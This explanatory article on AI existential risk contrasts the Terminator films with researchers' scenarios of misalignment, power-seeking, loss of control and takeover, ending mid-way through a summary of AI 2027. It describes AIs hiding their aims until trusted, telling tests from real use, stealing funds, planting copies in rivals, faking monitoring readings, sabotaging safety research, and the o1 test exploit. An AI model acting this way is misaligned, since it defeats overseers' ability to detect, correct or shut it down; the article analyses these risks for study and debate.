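# How superintelligent AI could end in catastrophe without a robot uprising

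## What "not like the Terminator" means

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or permanently destroy most of what humanity could otherwise achieve. As early as 1872, Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* explored the idea that machines might one day rule their makers. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) reports that the computing pioneer Alan Turing cited the novel in a piece published after his death. Two other early computing pioneers, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, raised similar concerns. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now lists loss of control among the risks that developers must assess.

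Most people know the idea of an AI catastrophe from the films *The Terminator* (1984) and *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991). Researchers who study the risk often begin by saying that they do not mean what happens in those films, but newcomers then have to guess which parts of the films the researchers reject.

### The film and its five features

In *The Terminator*, the American military hands its defense to a computer system named Skynet. Skynet concludes that all people are a threat, including those on its own side, and starts a nuclear war to exterminate them. Some people survive and form a resistance, so Skynet sends an android back in time to kill the resistance leader's mother before he is born. In *Terminator 2*, the war has a different cause. Skynet goes online on August 4, 1997, learns faster and faster, and becomes self-aware on August 29. Its operators panic and try to shut it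 down. Skynet then fires missiles at Russia, because the Russian counterstrike will destroy its enemies at home.

Viewers of *The Terminator* come away picturing machines that hate humanity, humanoid robots that do the killing, a single moment when the computer becomes self-aware, an open war, and a fair chance that humans win it.

The usual argument is that a superintelligent AI could do harm by pursuing a goal with nothing hostile in it. No one in the field argues that it would act out of hatred. The Conversation's *Your essential guide to the rise of the intelligent machines* gives the example of a spam filter that becomes very powerful. It could reduce spam by killing every spammer or shutting down the internet. A person told to "filter out the spam" understands many unspoken limits, but a machine has only the limits that its goal contains.

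Researchers also leave robots out of their scenarios. Arnold Schwarzenegger's Terminator is strong, armored and relentless, but it lacks extreme intelligence, which the same guide identifies as the one property to worry about. A system with no body could get rich on the stock market, break into other computers or become the adviser everyone depends on.

The idea of a machine waking up combines consciousness and suddenness. Hardly any argument for AI risk requires the system to be conscious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review for governments by a panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists abilities that could let a system escape control, including deception, persuasion and self-copying. It defines each by the system's observable outputs and their effects, without assuming that the system experiences anything. Researchers disagree about whether the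 change would be sudden. Some expect one system to go from harmless to dangerous in a short time, while others expect people to lose control gradually over years, without any one date marking the loss.

Few people expect an open war between humans and AI. While people can still switch a system off, it has good reason to hide its aims, since it can achieve nothing once it is off. After they lose that ability, it would have little need to fight them.

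The films' even fight between humans and machines fits worst with the concern about superintelligence, meaning an AI system, or a group of them, that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including strategy and research. The machines in the films never do anything especially clever, and human fighters beat them with guns and explosives. The Conversation's guide suggests a better comparison, between humans and chimpanzees. A human brain is only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, yet humans number in the billions and have industry, while a few hundred thousand chimpanzees use simple wooden tools and depend for their survival on what humans decide to preserve, without the two species being at war.

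### Catastrophe without extinction

Skynet tries to exterminate humanity, but researchers worry about a wider class of outcomes, which they call existential catastrophes. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) compares the two best-known definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential catastrophe as the "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or the "permanent and drastic destruction of ...". The philosopher Toby Ord defines it as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves treats the definitions as essentially equivalent, because extinction also destroys a species' potential and because Ord uses "humanity" as shorthand for "Earth-originating intelligent life".

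Both definitions include outcomes in which people survive. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) distinguishes extinction from unrecoverable collapse, a world without civilization, and from unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization survives but is locked into a terrible form. Greaves's examples include a nuclear war or pandemic that permanently leaves the survivors at subsistence level, and an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to control the whole world permanently. The definitions also exclude some outcomes that sound catastrophic. If another kind of being replaced *Homo sapiens* and had lives at least as rich, Greaves would not automatically call that a loss from an impartial point of view.

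Greaves prefers to measure humanity's "potential" by expected value, the average value of the possible futures, each weighted by its probability. If "potential" meant the best future still possible, almost nothing would destroy it. Greaves imagines a world dictatorship that will very probably last until humans die out but has about a 1% chance of falling. The best future is still possible, yet the takeover looks like a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented figures, that humanity could count on a future worth 100 units before the takeover, that the dictatorship is worth 2 and that extinction is worth 0. After the takeover, the expected value is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 2, or about 3, so the takeover has destroyed about 97% of what extinction would have destroyed. A takeover can thus qualify as an existential catastrophe even if it kills nobody.

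### Misalignment and instrumental goals

Misalignment means an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Sometimes developers cause it by rewarding a poor stand-in for what they want. It can also arise when the reward is right but the system learns the wrong goal from it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

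An error like that is harmless in a game. It becomes dangerous when combined with instrumental goals, which are useful for almost any final goal. Examples are gaining resources, self-preservation and freedom from interference. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent with a goal that extends into the future can usually do more for that goal if it still exists then. The agent therefore has a reason to keep existing, even if its designers placed no value on its survival.

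The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro had earlier called such tendencies "basic drives". Bostrom dislikes the phrase because it suggests an inner urge like the ones humans feel. People file their tax returns because trouble with the authorities would get in the way of nearly everything else they want, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

Public discussion often loses this distinction. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton described a test in which researchers told a chatbot to pursue a goal at all costs, then let it discover that its company meant to shut it down. He summarized the result as "They want to survive like we do." In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026), a reporter asked Hinton whether the chatbot had a survival instinct. He answered with Bostrom's argument about agents that can create subgoals, which is a much weaker claim than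 his summary.

Bostrom argues that great intelligence does not by itself make a system kind. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, and that skill can serve almost any goal. A highly intelligent system could have no goal except to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Even if there are moral truths, an excellent planner may lack the ability to grasp them. People find this hard to imagine because every intelligent mind they have met is human, and human minds are very similar compared with the range of minds that could exist.

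In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) denies that the argument applies to large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. Heylighen argues that these models absorb human values along with human knowledge because they learn from human writing, and that they have no urge to preserve themselves or to dominate because they have no body to keep alive. Heylighen adds that a mind without values to determine what is relevant would face more possible outcomes than any computer could evaluate.

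The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Bostrom's thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and purpose are possible, and he says it does not show which would be easy to build. His argument about self-preservation does not assume an urge to survive. A system may also understand what people value without being motivated to act on it, as The Conversation's guide illustrates with the spam filter. Heylighen's point about human writing still matters, because a model that has learned from it starts much nearer to human concerns than an AI whose goal is to count grains of sand. He also accepts that AI systems exploit badly specified rewards.

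### Active and passive loss of control

Loss of control means that humans can no longer direct, correct or shut down AI systems. The definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, so a chatbot that misbehaves until its developer fixes it does not qualify.

Loss of control is active when the systems resist, for example by concealing what they do, disabling monitoring or copying themselves to places where nobody can reach them. Skynet's reaction to its operators is an example. Someone could cause active loss of control on purpose, by designing or instructing a system to escape oversight, but researchers have focused mostly on the unintended kind. The 2026 report lists three things that would have to come together: systems with the necessary abilities, a tendency to use those abilities against human control, and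 people who deploy such systems where they can do harm. Experts disagree about how likely that is, and some regard it as implausible.

Loss of control is passive when people hand decisions over to AI systems that do not resist human control. According to the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), this can happen because the systems' decisions become too opaque, complex or fast for anyone to oversee, or because people trust the systems so much that they stop checking. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) adds competitive pressure as a reason to delegate. On a small scale, a bank might let software approve its loans and then dismiss everyone who knew how to judge a borrower. The software has done only what the bank asked, but the bank can no longer tell whether it is lending well or quickly take the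 job back.

Misalignment and loss of control can therefore occur separately. Uuk and colleagues point out that people may still control a misaligned system if their safeguards are good enough, although researchers dispute whether any safeguards would hold against a very capable one. A society could also gradually enter passive loss of control through systems that follow their instructions.

There is no generally accepted definition of loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, compared definitions in laws, reports and research papers. Some tie the term to superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". The EU's code of practice allows for recovery, but the first *International AI Safety Report* describes a state with no clear path to regaining control. Stix and colleagues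 propose a scale that runs from deviations people can easily contain, through great damage they can contain only with great difficulty, to permanent events such as extinction. They leave out slow human disempowerment because its nature is uncertain. This suits officials who plan for emergencies, but it excludes the cases least like the *Terminator* films.

### The dispute over the comparison

In March 2021 the journalist Matthew Yglesias played a clip from *Terminator 2* on the podcast *The Weeds* and asked whether the danger was real. His guest Kelsey Piper, a journalist who covers AI risk, replied that the risk does not look much like the film. Piper thought stories about robots with "a deep loathing for humanity" had damaged the field by making it sound ridiculous, and suggested the cigarette company Philip Morris as a better comparison.

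The writer Sam Harris had taken the same view in a 2018 interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic theorist of AI risk. Harris called the film scenario a cartoon fear that nobody serious holds, though he accepted that some possible path leads to armies of malicious robots. Yudkowsky complained about journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article. He said nobody on his side thinks a computer will start wanting to hurt people for no reason: "Everything here is supposed to be cause and effect."

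The pseudonymous essayist skluug collected these remarks in 2022 and answered that the films contain no such hatred. Skynet attacks because it sees people as a threat, and in *Terminator 2* because its operators are about to shut it down. Its self-defense is an instrumental goal. HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey* turns on its crew for a similar reason, because they discuss disconnecting it, which would endanger the mission. skluug suspects that critics are thinking of *The Matrix*, where a machine compares humanity to a plague. On this reading, the films illustrate the researchers' two-step argument that people may build AI more powerful than themselves and that this AI may not share their goals.

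skluug grants that the films mostly leave out superintelligence, which is why the war is "a broadly fair fight". There would be no film if humans stood no chance. But a critic who presses this point has shown that the real danger is "worse than Terminator", which is an odd way to reassure anyone.

In Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*, Yglesias sides with skluug. He separates the android, who gets most of the screen time, from Skynet's nuclear strike, which happens offscreen, and defends only the comparison with Skynet. He notes that the first two films explain the strike differently. In *The Terminator*, a defense system ordered to eliminate threats counts everyone as a threat, which is close to what researchers mean by misalignment. In *Terminator 2*, humans really are about to destroy Skynet, and it attacks to save itself. Yglesias also draws a policy lesson from the third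 film. The heroine of *Terminator 2* tries to prevent Skynet by destroying the research program behind it, but in the third film she turns out to have only delayed it, because armed forces that fear their rivals keep building such systems.

Sceptics of AI risk use the film to dismiss fears of a takeover. *Don't Fear the Terminator*, in Scientific American, draws on neuroscience to argue that such fears confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate, which an AI would not have. This is a good answer to the film as people remember it, but it does not address the instrumental argument, in which a system with no wish to rule gathers power because power helps with its task.

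Some readers of skluug's essay raised a more practical objection. Engineers and policymakers have to decide quickly which proposals deserve their time, and many already doubt this one. They may stop listening before the argument begins if the speaker seems to have taken the idea from a science fiction film. Other readers complained that the comparison misplaces the danger. An audience that pictures androids may conclude that the world is safe as long as nobody builds robot soldiers, because three hours of humans winning gunfights leave a stronger impression than a few lines about Skynet's motives. One researcher had the opposite experience in his own conversations, where people easily set aside the time travel and the film made the risk feel real to them. All of this evidence is anecdotal, since nobody in the exchange had tested either message on an audience.

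skluug is right about Skynet's motive, and the common complaint about hatred gets the films wrong. The comparison with the films fits active loss of control to a single system. Even the AI researcher Paul Christiano, whose scenarios a Vox article had contrasted with the film, agreed that one of them "really is more like Terminator". But the films show nothing like passive loss of control, and anyone who watches for a Skynet will miss a catastrophe in which no machine turns on its operators.

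### The scenarios side by side

Researchers' main scenarios differ from the film in different ways, and three questions help to tell them apart. The first is whether there is a single culprit. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, if there is enough disruption. The second is whether the change is sudden. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) contrasts a quick, overt takeover with threats and weaknesses that build up to a trigger point. The third is whether anyone has to die. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* lists extinction as only one possible result when people cannot regain control, alongside a dystopia and the complete marginalization of humanity. The final column of the table gives the minimum each scenario requires, and what would probably happen may go far beyond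 that.

| Scenario | Is there a single culprit? | Is it sudden? | Does anyone have to die? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The *Terminator* films | Yes, Skynet | Yes | Yes, most of humanity |
| Extinction as a side effect | Yes, one AI system or several acting together | Possibly | Yes, everyone |
| Takeover by stealth | Yes, one AI system or several acting together | Long hidden preparation, then a quick end | No, though many versions end in extinction |
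| Systems that pursue the wrong measure | No | No, though a breakdown may follow | No |
| Gradual disempowerment | No | No | No |
| Collapse with no single cause | No | Slow build-up, then a tipping point | Probably many people, not necessarily all |
| Permanent rule by a few | Yes, a small group of people with AI | Either way | No |
| Futures that survive but hold little of value | No | Either way | No |

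## Extinction as a side effect of goals that leave people out

An AI system could kill everyone without having any aim that concerns people, much as engineers who flood a valley for a reservoir drown the animals that live there. Arguments that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction usually take this form. They have five premises:

1. People build an AI system that is far more capable than humanity and that pursues goals.
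2. Those goals give human survival little or no weight.
3. More resources and less interference would help with nearly any goal.
4. The system is capable enough to get its way.
5. In getting its way, it uses up what people need to live, or it removes people because they are an obstacle.

If all five are true, humanity dies out. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of debates about AI risk, found 14 versions of this reasoning among 12 speakers. *Scenarios and supporting arguments*, by the research group AI Impacts, calls the broader case for a takeover by AI systems with bad goals the most suggestive argument for existential risk, "though not watertight". The group adds that the destruction of everything is very implausible, so anyone who predicts it has a heavy burden of proof.

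### From paperclips to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The best-known illustration comes from Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He imagined a well-meaning team of programmers who make a big mistake and build a superintelligence whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips. It turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal. The paperclips stand for any arbitrary goal. Bostrom still thought in 2003 that building superintelligence soon, with great care, would reduce the total risk to humanity, because it could help prevent other disasters.

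Omohundro illustrated instrumental goals with a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk from March 2008, he said that it would resist anyone who tried to switch it off, copy itself to other machines and take space, energy and matter, behaving "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". In his paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he wrote that these tendencies will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

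Bostrom argued in 2012 that giving a system a modest goal may not limit the resources it seeks. Suppose a system wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it cannot be perfectly certain that it counted correctly or that each one meets the specification, so it can always use more resources to check again. Each check adds less than the one before, but the system keeps checking as long as it has nothing better to do and the checks use up nothing it values. A system that cared about only one planet would similarly have reason to collect resources elsewhere to defend it. Bostrom thinks expansion would also take few resources, because one successful probe that copies itself could start the settlement of much of the observable universe.

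Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the argument most bluntly in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In Bostrom's account, programmers write a goal and get it wrong, but Soares explained on the podcast Clearer Thinking that developers of modern AI do not write goals at all, because these systems are "grown rather than crafted". Training adjusts a huge network until it performs well, and the book argues that a sufficiently intelligent system will end up with lasting goals only loosely related to what its developers trained it for. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that such a system would win a conflict with humans as easily as chess programs beat the best human players.

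### How growth alone could make Earth uninhabitable

An AI's industry could kill people by making the planet too hot for them. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Earth loses heat only by radiating it into space, at a rate proportional to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. To radiate 10% more heat, Earth's absolute temperature would have to rise by about 2.4%, since the fourth root of 1.1 is about 1.024.

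Sunlight reaches Earth at about 1,361 watts per square meter, and the planet blocks a disc of about 1.27 × 10<sup>14</sup> square meters, so it intercepts about 1.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts. It reflects roughly 30% of that and absorbs the other 1.2 × 10<sup>17</sup>. Humanity uses around 620 exajoules of energy a year, or about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> watts. Energy use would have to grow 600-fold, a little over nine doublings, to equal 10% of the absorbed sunlight. Earth now radiates to space like an object at 255 kelvin, and that much extra heat would raise this temperature by about 2.4%, to 261 kelvin. The planet would warm by about 6 °C, and feedbacks such as the extra water vapor in warmer air would probably add to that.

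At 2% growth a year, energy use doubles every 35 years and would take more than three centuries to reach that point. An economy in which machines build more machines could grow much faster. If it doubled every year, it would get there in less than ten years. Warming of 6 °C is about the difference between the coldest part of the last ice age and the preindustrial climate, and some people would survive it. But after a little more than three further doublings, energy use would equal all the sunlight Earth absorbs. By the same formula, the planet would then warm by about 48 °C, to an average surface temperature above 60 °C.

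The calculation covers only heat that would not otherwise be on Earth, such as heat from nuclear reactors or from sunlight that satellites collect in space and beam down. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that the planet would have absorbed anyway, but they would threaten people by taking light that crops need. To supply 1.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> watts, panels that turned a fifth of the light into power would have to cover more than half of the planet, oceans included. An AI that put some value on people could avoid all this by moving its industry into space, so the heat would be fatal only if the AI kept growing on Earth and did not care about people.

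### Would a trained system keep wanting more?

The paperclip maker never stops because it has a single goal with no upper limit. Today's systems learn from a wide range of human writing and then practice many kinds of task, so they are unlikely to end up with only one goal. They might have a mix of goals, most of them easy to satisfy.

Yudkowsky argues that companies will not want easygoing systems. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), he imagines an OpenAI system that escapes into the woods with a small solar panel and bothers nobody. He expects that OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. Companies profit from systems that solve hard problems, and persistence helps a system solve them.

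Yudkowsky's example is a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The model had to break into a program and read a secret piece of text, but the program had not started because of a fault in the test. The model scanned the network, found another flaw in the test system, started a new copy of the program and made it print the text. Yudkowsky compares this with the chess program Stockfish, which competes for every pawn without having any feelings about pawns. A version that let its opponent have a few pawns once it was sure of winning would be harder to build, since someone would have to add that behavior.

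He also thinks a mix of goals would not help. If a system learned a hundred goals, at least one would probably have no upper limit, and that one would be enough to make it pursue all the Sun's energy. Even a system that put little effort into its goals might build another that worked on them relentlessly.

The o1 episode is good evidence that training on difficult problems makes a system persist at a task it is given. It is weaker evidence about a system that has no task. The argument from a hundred goals is stronger, but it complicates Yudkowsky's conclusion, because if training is so messy that one goal is likely to be unlimited, another could easily be about people.

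### Is power useful for nearly any goal?

Philosophers who examined the premise about resources and interference found it harder to establish than it looks. J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to work out how agents with randomly chosen basic desires would tend to act. He found that they would favor choices that leave less to chance, preserve their present desires and keep more options open later. He found no similar tendency toward the other items on Bostrom's list, such as gaining resources, and concluded that his results only weakly support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe.

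*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews the informal arguments and the mathematical theorems, chiefly those of the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues. Thorstad argues that none of them establishes a claim strong enough to support the case for existential risk. Most people would find extra money useful for nearly everything they want, yet very few rob banks. So for extinction to follow, power must be more than useful. It must be worth taking at everyone else's expense, even after accounting for the difficulty and danger of taking it.

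Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least some truth in the idea that power helps with most goals. He doubts that the idea predicts much, because it is often impossible to say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. This is less of a problem when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Bostrom conceded in 2012 that an agent with rivals of similar strength, or without easy ways to gather resources, may not find expansion worth the trouble.

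These objections are therefore strongest for AI systems of middling ability, which would have good reasons to compromise with people and with one another. They are much weaker for the system the extinction argument describes, a single system that could defeat everyone. So the argument depends more than it first seems to on the premise that the system can get its way, because that premise also supports the claim that the system would want to take over.

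### The price of sunlight

Some optimists think that superintelligent AI would leave Earth alone because space is so large. Earth occupies only about 4.5 × 10<sup>-10</sup> of the sky as seen from the Sun. If the AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, a structure called a Dyson sphere, it could leave a gap for Earth's sunlight and lose only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output.

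Yudkowsky replies with the example of Bernard Arnault, a businessman whose fortune he gives as $170 billion. The same fraction of that fortune is about $77, and Arnault will not give a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. He would need a reason to want to. An AI with no interest in people would lose a little by leaving the gap and gain nothing.

Yudkowsky adds that if developers could make an AI care about people, they would not need the solar system to be large. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion of them need 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that falls on Earth. He is right that the size of space is not in itself a reason to spare anyone. But the small amount of energy people need becomes important if the AI has even a slight reason to keep them alive.

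### Would people stay useful?

People might give an AI such a reason by being worth trading with. Two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country makes 30 of both for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead makes all the buns, Sylvania makes most of the hot dogs, and they trade, each has just as much to eat, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

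But this assumes that both countries go on existing whatever happens. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was often worth less than their feed, and owners sent them to the slaughterhouse. A superintelligence might likewise value the land and sunlight people use more than anything people could make with them. As the post *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* explains, the theory also doesn't show why a stronger party would trade for what it can take by force.

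*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) addresses this objection by modeling a misaligned, greedy AI that is stronger than humanity and decides whether to trade with people or steal from them. If people can flee, stealing everything drives them away and reduces what the AI can take later, so it steals less. If they are trapped, they can threaten to produce only enough for subsistence. Theft would then bring in nothing, so a patient AI does better by paying in advance for the goods it would otherwise have stolen.

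Threatening to withhold work would protect people only if the AI wanted something they make. Soares replies in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a drone could do the work without payment. Others point out that people don't trade with ants mainly because nobody can explain a job to an ant, whereas AI systems and people can talk. Being able to talk removes one barrier to trade, but it doesn't make a human worker cheaper than a machine built for the job. Usefulness could protect people while an AI still depends on human factories and power plants, but it would protect them least after the AI had replaced those, which is when people would die according to the extinction argument.

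### Would it care a little?

The other possible reason to spare people is that the AI cares about them slightly. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research argues that very little concern would be enough. He agrees that an AI with total power and no reason to keep humans alive would end up killing all of them, probably through the growth of its industry. But sparing them would mainly just delay that growth. Moving people into shelters before the oceans boiled would probably take less than a month of delay, and very likely less than a year. Greenblatt estimates that this would use up well under one billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. Leaving the Earth's environment intact would take more, but he thinks it would probably still be less than a billionth.

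Greenblatt describes three cases in which an AI's slight concern for people would not save them. The AI might be so impatient that a month's delay mattered a great deal to it. Several AIs might be racing one another, so that none could slow down without falling behind. Or the AI might never act on its concern, as large human organizations often neglect things they care about a little, even when those things would take few resources.

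Some readers of the *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that an AI that cares slightly about people would not necessarily give them even a small share of its resources. One reader argued that someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents spends the whole fruit budget on peaches, not 1% of it on apples. By the same reasoning, an AI would not give up a galaxy to spare Earth if there were anything it would rather do with the galaxy. Greenblatt answered that he means a kind of concern that accepts small sacrifices even when something better is available. Most people would not kill an alien species to gain one more galaxy, however much they could do with it.

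Yudkowsky and Soares raise a different problem in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an essay on their book's website. They argue that caring about people in the right way is a narrow target, and that an AI's other preferences would distort any concern it had for them. People who love nature might still want to edit out the parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that liked humans might want to edit them too. It might count every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, or grant every wish without safeguards until somebody wished for the end of humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as examples of the many ways to miss the target, and they expect the actual failure to come earlier and be stranger.

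Much of the disagreement is about how naturally minds come to respect what other beings want. Greenblatt notes that humans do so to some extent, although nobody designed them to. One of his critics replies that humans are a single example and that minds with a different origin should have different desires. Heylighen's point about human writing weakens this reply, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect a system's early kindness to change as it becomes more capable and gains options it didn't have in training. Neither side can test its view on a superintelligence. The kind of concern an AI has for humans may also matter more than the strength of that concern, since an AI that strongly wanted to keep humans the way it preferred them could leave survivors who would not feel lucky to be alive.

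Greenblatt also thinks that others might trade with the AI to keep people alive. An expanding AI could one day meet aliens who care whether humans survive. He includes a more speculative version, called acausal trade, in which parties who can never communicate still cooperate because each can predict what the other would do. Critics doubt that these trading partners would want what people want. Some might trade for a frozen copy of humanity to study, or for humans in something like a zoo.

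### Estimates of how many people would die

Greenblatt quantifies these considerations for the case in which misaligned AI systems have seized practically all power. He counts a person as dead if, without their consent, an AI rewires their brain so thoroughly that they become someone else. He counts humanity as extinct if a takeover leads to the death of every human within 300 years.

| Cause of death | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
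|---|---|---|
| Growth of the AI's industry | About 30% of people on average | 15% |
| The takeover itself, if industrial growth does not cause extinction | About 25% of people on average | 5% |
| An AI that actively wants to kill people or change them | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| All causes together | About 50% of people on average | About 25% |

The figure for industry comes from a chain of guesses. Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and about 20% likely that such a motive would not be enough. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives a chance of roughly 70% that the AI has the motive and that it is enough. He adjusts this upward because the AI might care a good deal more than slightly, or might not want rapid growth at all. That leaves a chance of about 25% that industry kills a large share of humanity. He calls the piece "pretty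 low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic, so his reasoning is more useful than the final figures.

Replying later to comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he raised his estimate of the chance that industrial growth kills most people from about 25% to about 35%. He also raised the chance of something effectively like extinction, apparently from the same cause, from 15% to about 25%. He thought it 35% likely that an AI would care enough by itself to spend more than one part in ten billion of its resources on human survival. He thought it 75% likely that trade would give it enough reason to do so, if it cared about such trade and nobody offered more for a different outcome. One reader put the chance that the AI would have any of these reasons to keep people alive at no more than 10 to 15%. One commenter on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, by contrast, put the chance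 that a takeover kills billions closer to 50% than to 99%.

Readers also disputed how many people would die in the takeover itself. Greenblatt had argued that human coups kill surprisingly few people because bloodshed provokes resistance, and that the same might hold for AI takeovers. His critics answered that coup leaders want a living population to govern, and an AI would not. Greenblatt replied that coups are often nearly bloodless even in countries that get most of their wealth from minerals and need few of their citizens. A critic objected that such regimes have to sell the minerals abroad and fear sanctions, whereas an AI planning to take over the world would not need foreign customers. That objection seems fair for an AI that no longer depends on people, but an AI still gathering strength would have the same reason as any plotter to avoid alarming them.

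In another response to Greenblatt, the writer argues that an AI is unlikely to kill billions of people and then leave the rest in peace. People who saw the oceans about to boil would fight, so an AI would either fail early or set out to remove them as a threat. The writer compares this to fatal airliner crashes, about half of which kill everyone on board, while only a small minority kill about half the passengers. They estimate that a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average, with nearly all of the deaths in worlds where almost nobody survives. Greenblatt thinks a disagreement of this size should not change what anyone does now, because the survivors of a takeover would have lost control of the future anyway.

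## Takeover by stealth, and whether it could kill everyone

The extinction argument depends on an AI system that can overcome human resistance, but any new AI system starts out weak. It runs on computers owned by people who can enter the building or cut the power. In most stories of takeover, in which AI systems gain control over the world's main decisions and resources against human wishes, the system therefore cooperates for months or years and moves against people only after they can no longer stop it. Taking control would not necessarily enable it to kill everyone, because eight billion people live in very different places and some of them are hard to reach.

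### From good behavior to control

A misaligned system that can be switched off has reason to hide its aims and win trust before it tries to take control. If it works hard and passes its safety tests, its developers give it more work, access and trust, so it gains little by breaking out of a data center when they are about to put it in charge.

Good behavior in tests is poor evidence that an AI is honest if the AI can tell when it is being tested. Suppose, with invented figures, that developers see a 10% chance that a system is only pretending to be honest. If it can always tell a test from real work, it passes every test, as an honest system would, and their estimate should stay at 10% however many tests they run. If it fails to recognize one test in ten, and each failure exposes it, it has only about a 12% chance of passing 20 tests. A clean record should then lower the developers' estimate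 to about 1.3%. So a secret takeover requires either an AI that almost never makes such mistakes or developers who explain them away.

The system also needs resources of its own. It could earn money online or steal it from banks and cryptocurrency exchanges, then rent computers and hire people. Most of its helpers would not have to know whom they were working for, just as a police officer who finds an arrest warrant in a database usually makes the arrest without asking who entered it.

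A stealthy takeover could also spread through the AI industry. A company might rely on an AI adviser it does not understand, keeping the adviser secret because its steady stream of improvements helps the company stay ahead. Meanwhile, the adviser could break into competitors' computers and plant versions of itself there, so that systems that look like rivals all serve the same goals. A company that got nervous and shut its adviser down would fall behind the others. This would not require rapid progress and could take 20 years, provided that companies and countries kept competing.

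The computer worm Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear equipment while technicians saw false readings, is a small precedent for this kind of deception. If an AI controlled the systems that people use to monitor the world, they could keep seeing normal readings long after they had lost control. By then the AI would have many ways to deal with them, and the outcome would be much the same whichever it chose.

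Yudkowsky and Soares tell a version of this story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, about a fictional AI named Sable. It escapes from the company that built it, gets money and human helpers over the internet, and releases an engineered virus that gives people cancer. The frightened survivors hand over more computers and more of their work to AI. Sable needs this help until it can do without people.

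### The race ending of *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published a much more detailed story with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues in *AI 2027* (2025). They drew on about 25 war games and comments from more than 100 people. The scenario splits into two endings at a single decision, and everyone dies in the one called "race".

A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses its AI systems to speed up its own research. By September 2027 it runs 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4, each a better AI researcher than any human and about 50 times as fast. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks. Honesty was rewarded only where the trainers could check the answers, so elsewhere Agent-4 learned to look honest. Its goals are to keep doing research, gain influence and stay in operation, and it gives human preferences roughly as much weight as most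 people give those of insects.

In the fictional scenario AI 2027, OpenBrain gives Agent-4 the job of designing its successor. Agent-4 plans to make Agent-5 loyal to itself, and it deliberately does poor work on the small part of safety research that could expose it. An older system, Agent-3, notices that adding noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their results on some safety research, as if they had been using part of their intelligence to spoil it. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover, but such probes give false alarms too. A whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the New York Times. With a Chinese competitor two months behind, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

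After that, people gradually hand over control. Agent-5 knows what evidence would alarm the committee and makes sure none appears. By December 2027 it is advising members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders, most of whom talk to it for hours every day. It could plausibly stage a coup at this point, but people might still manage to shut it down, so it mostly follows the rules. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the story would work even if Agent-5 had only the political skill of a typical corporate lobbyist.

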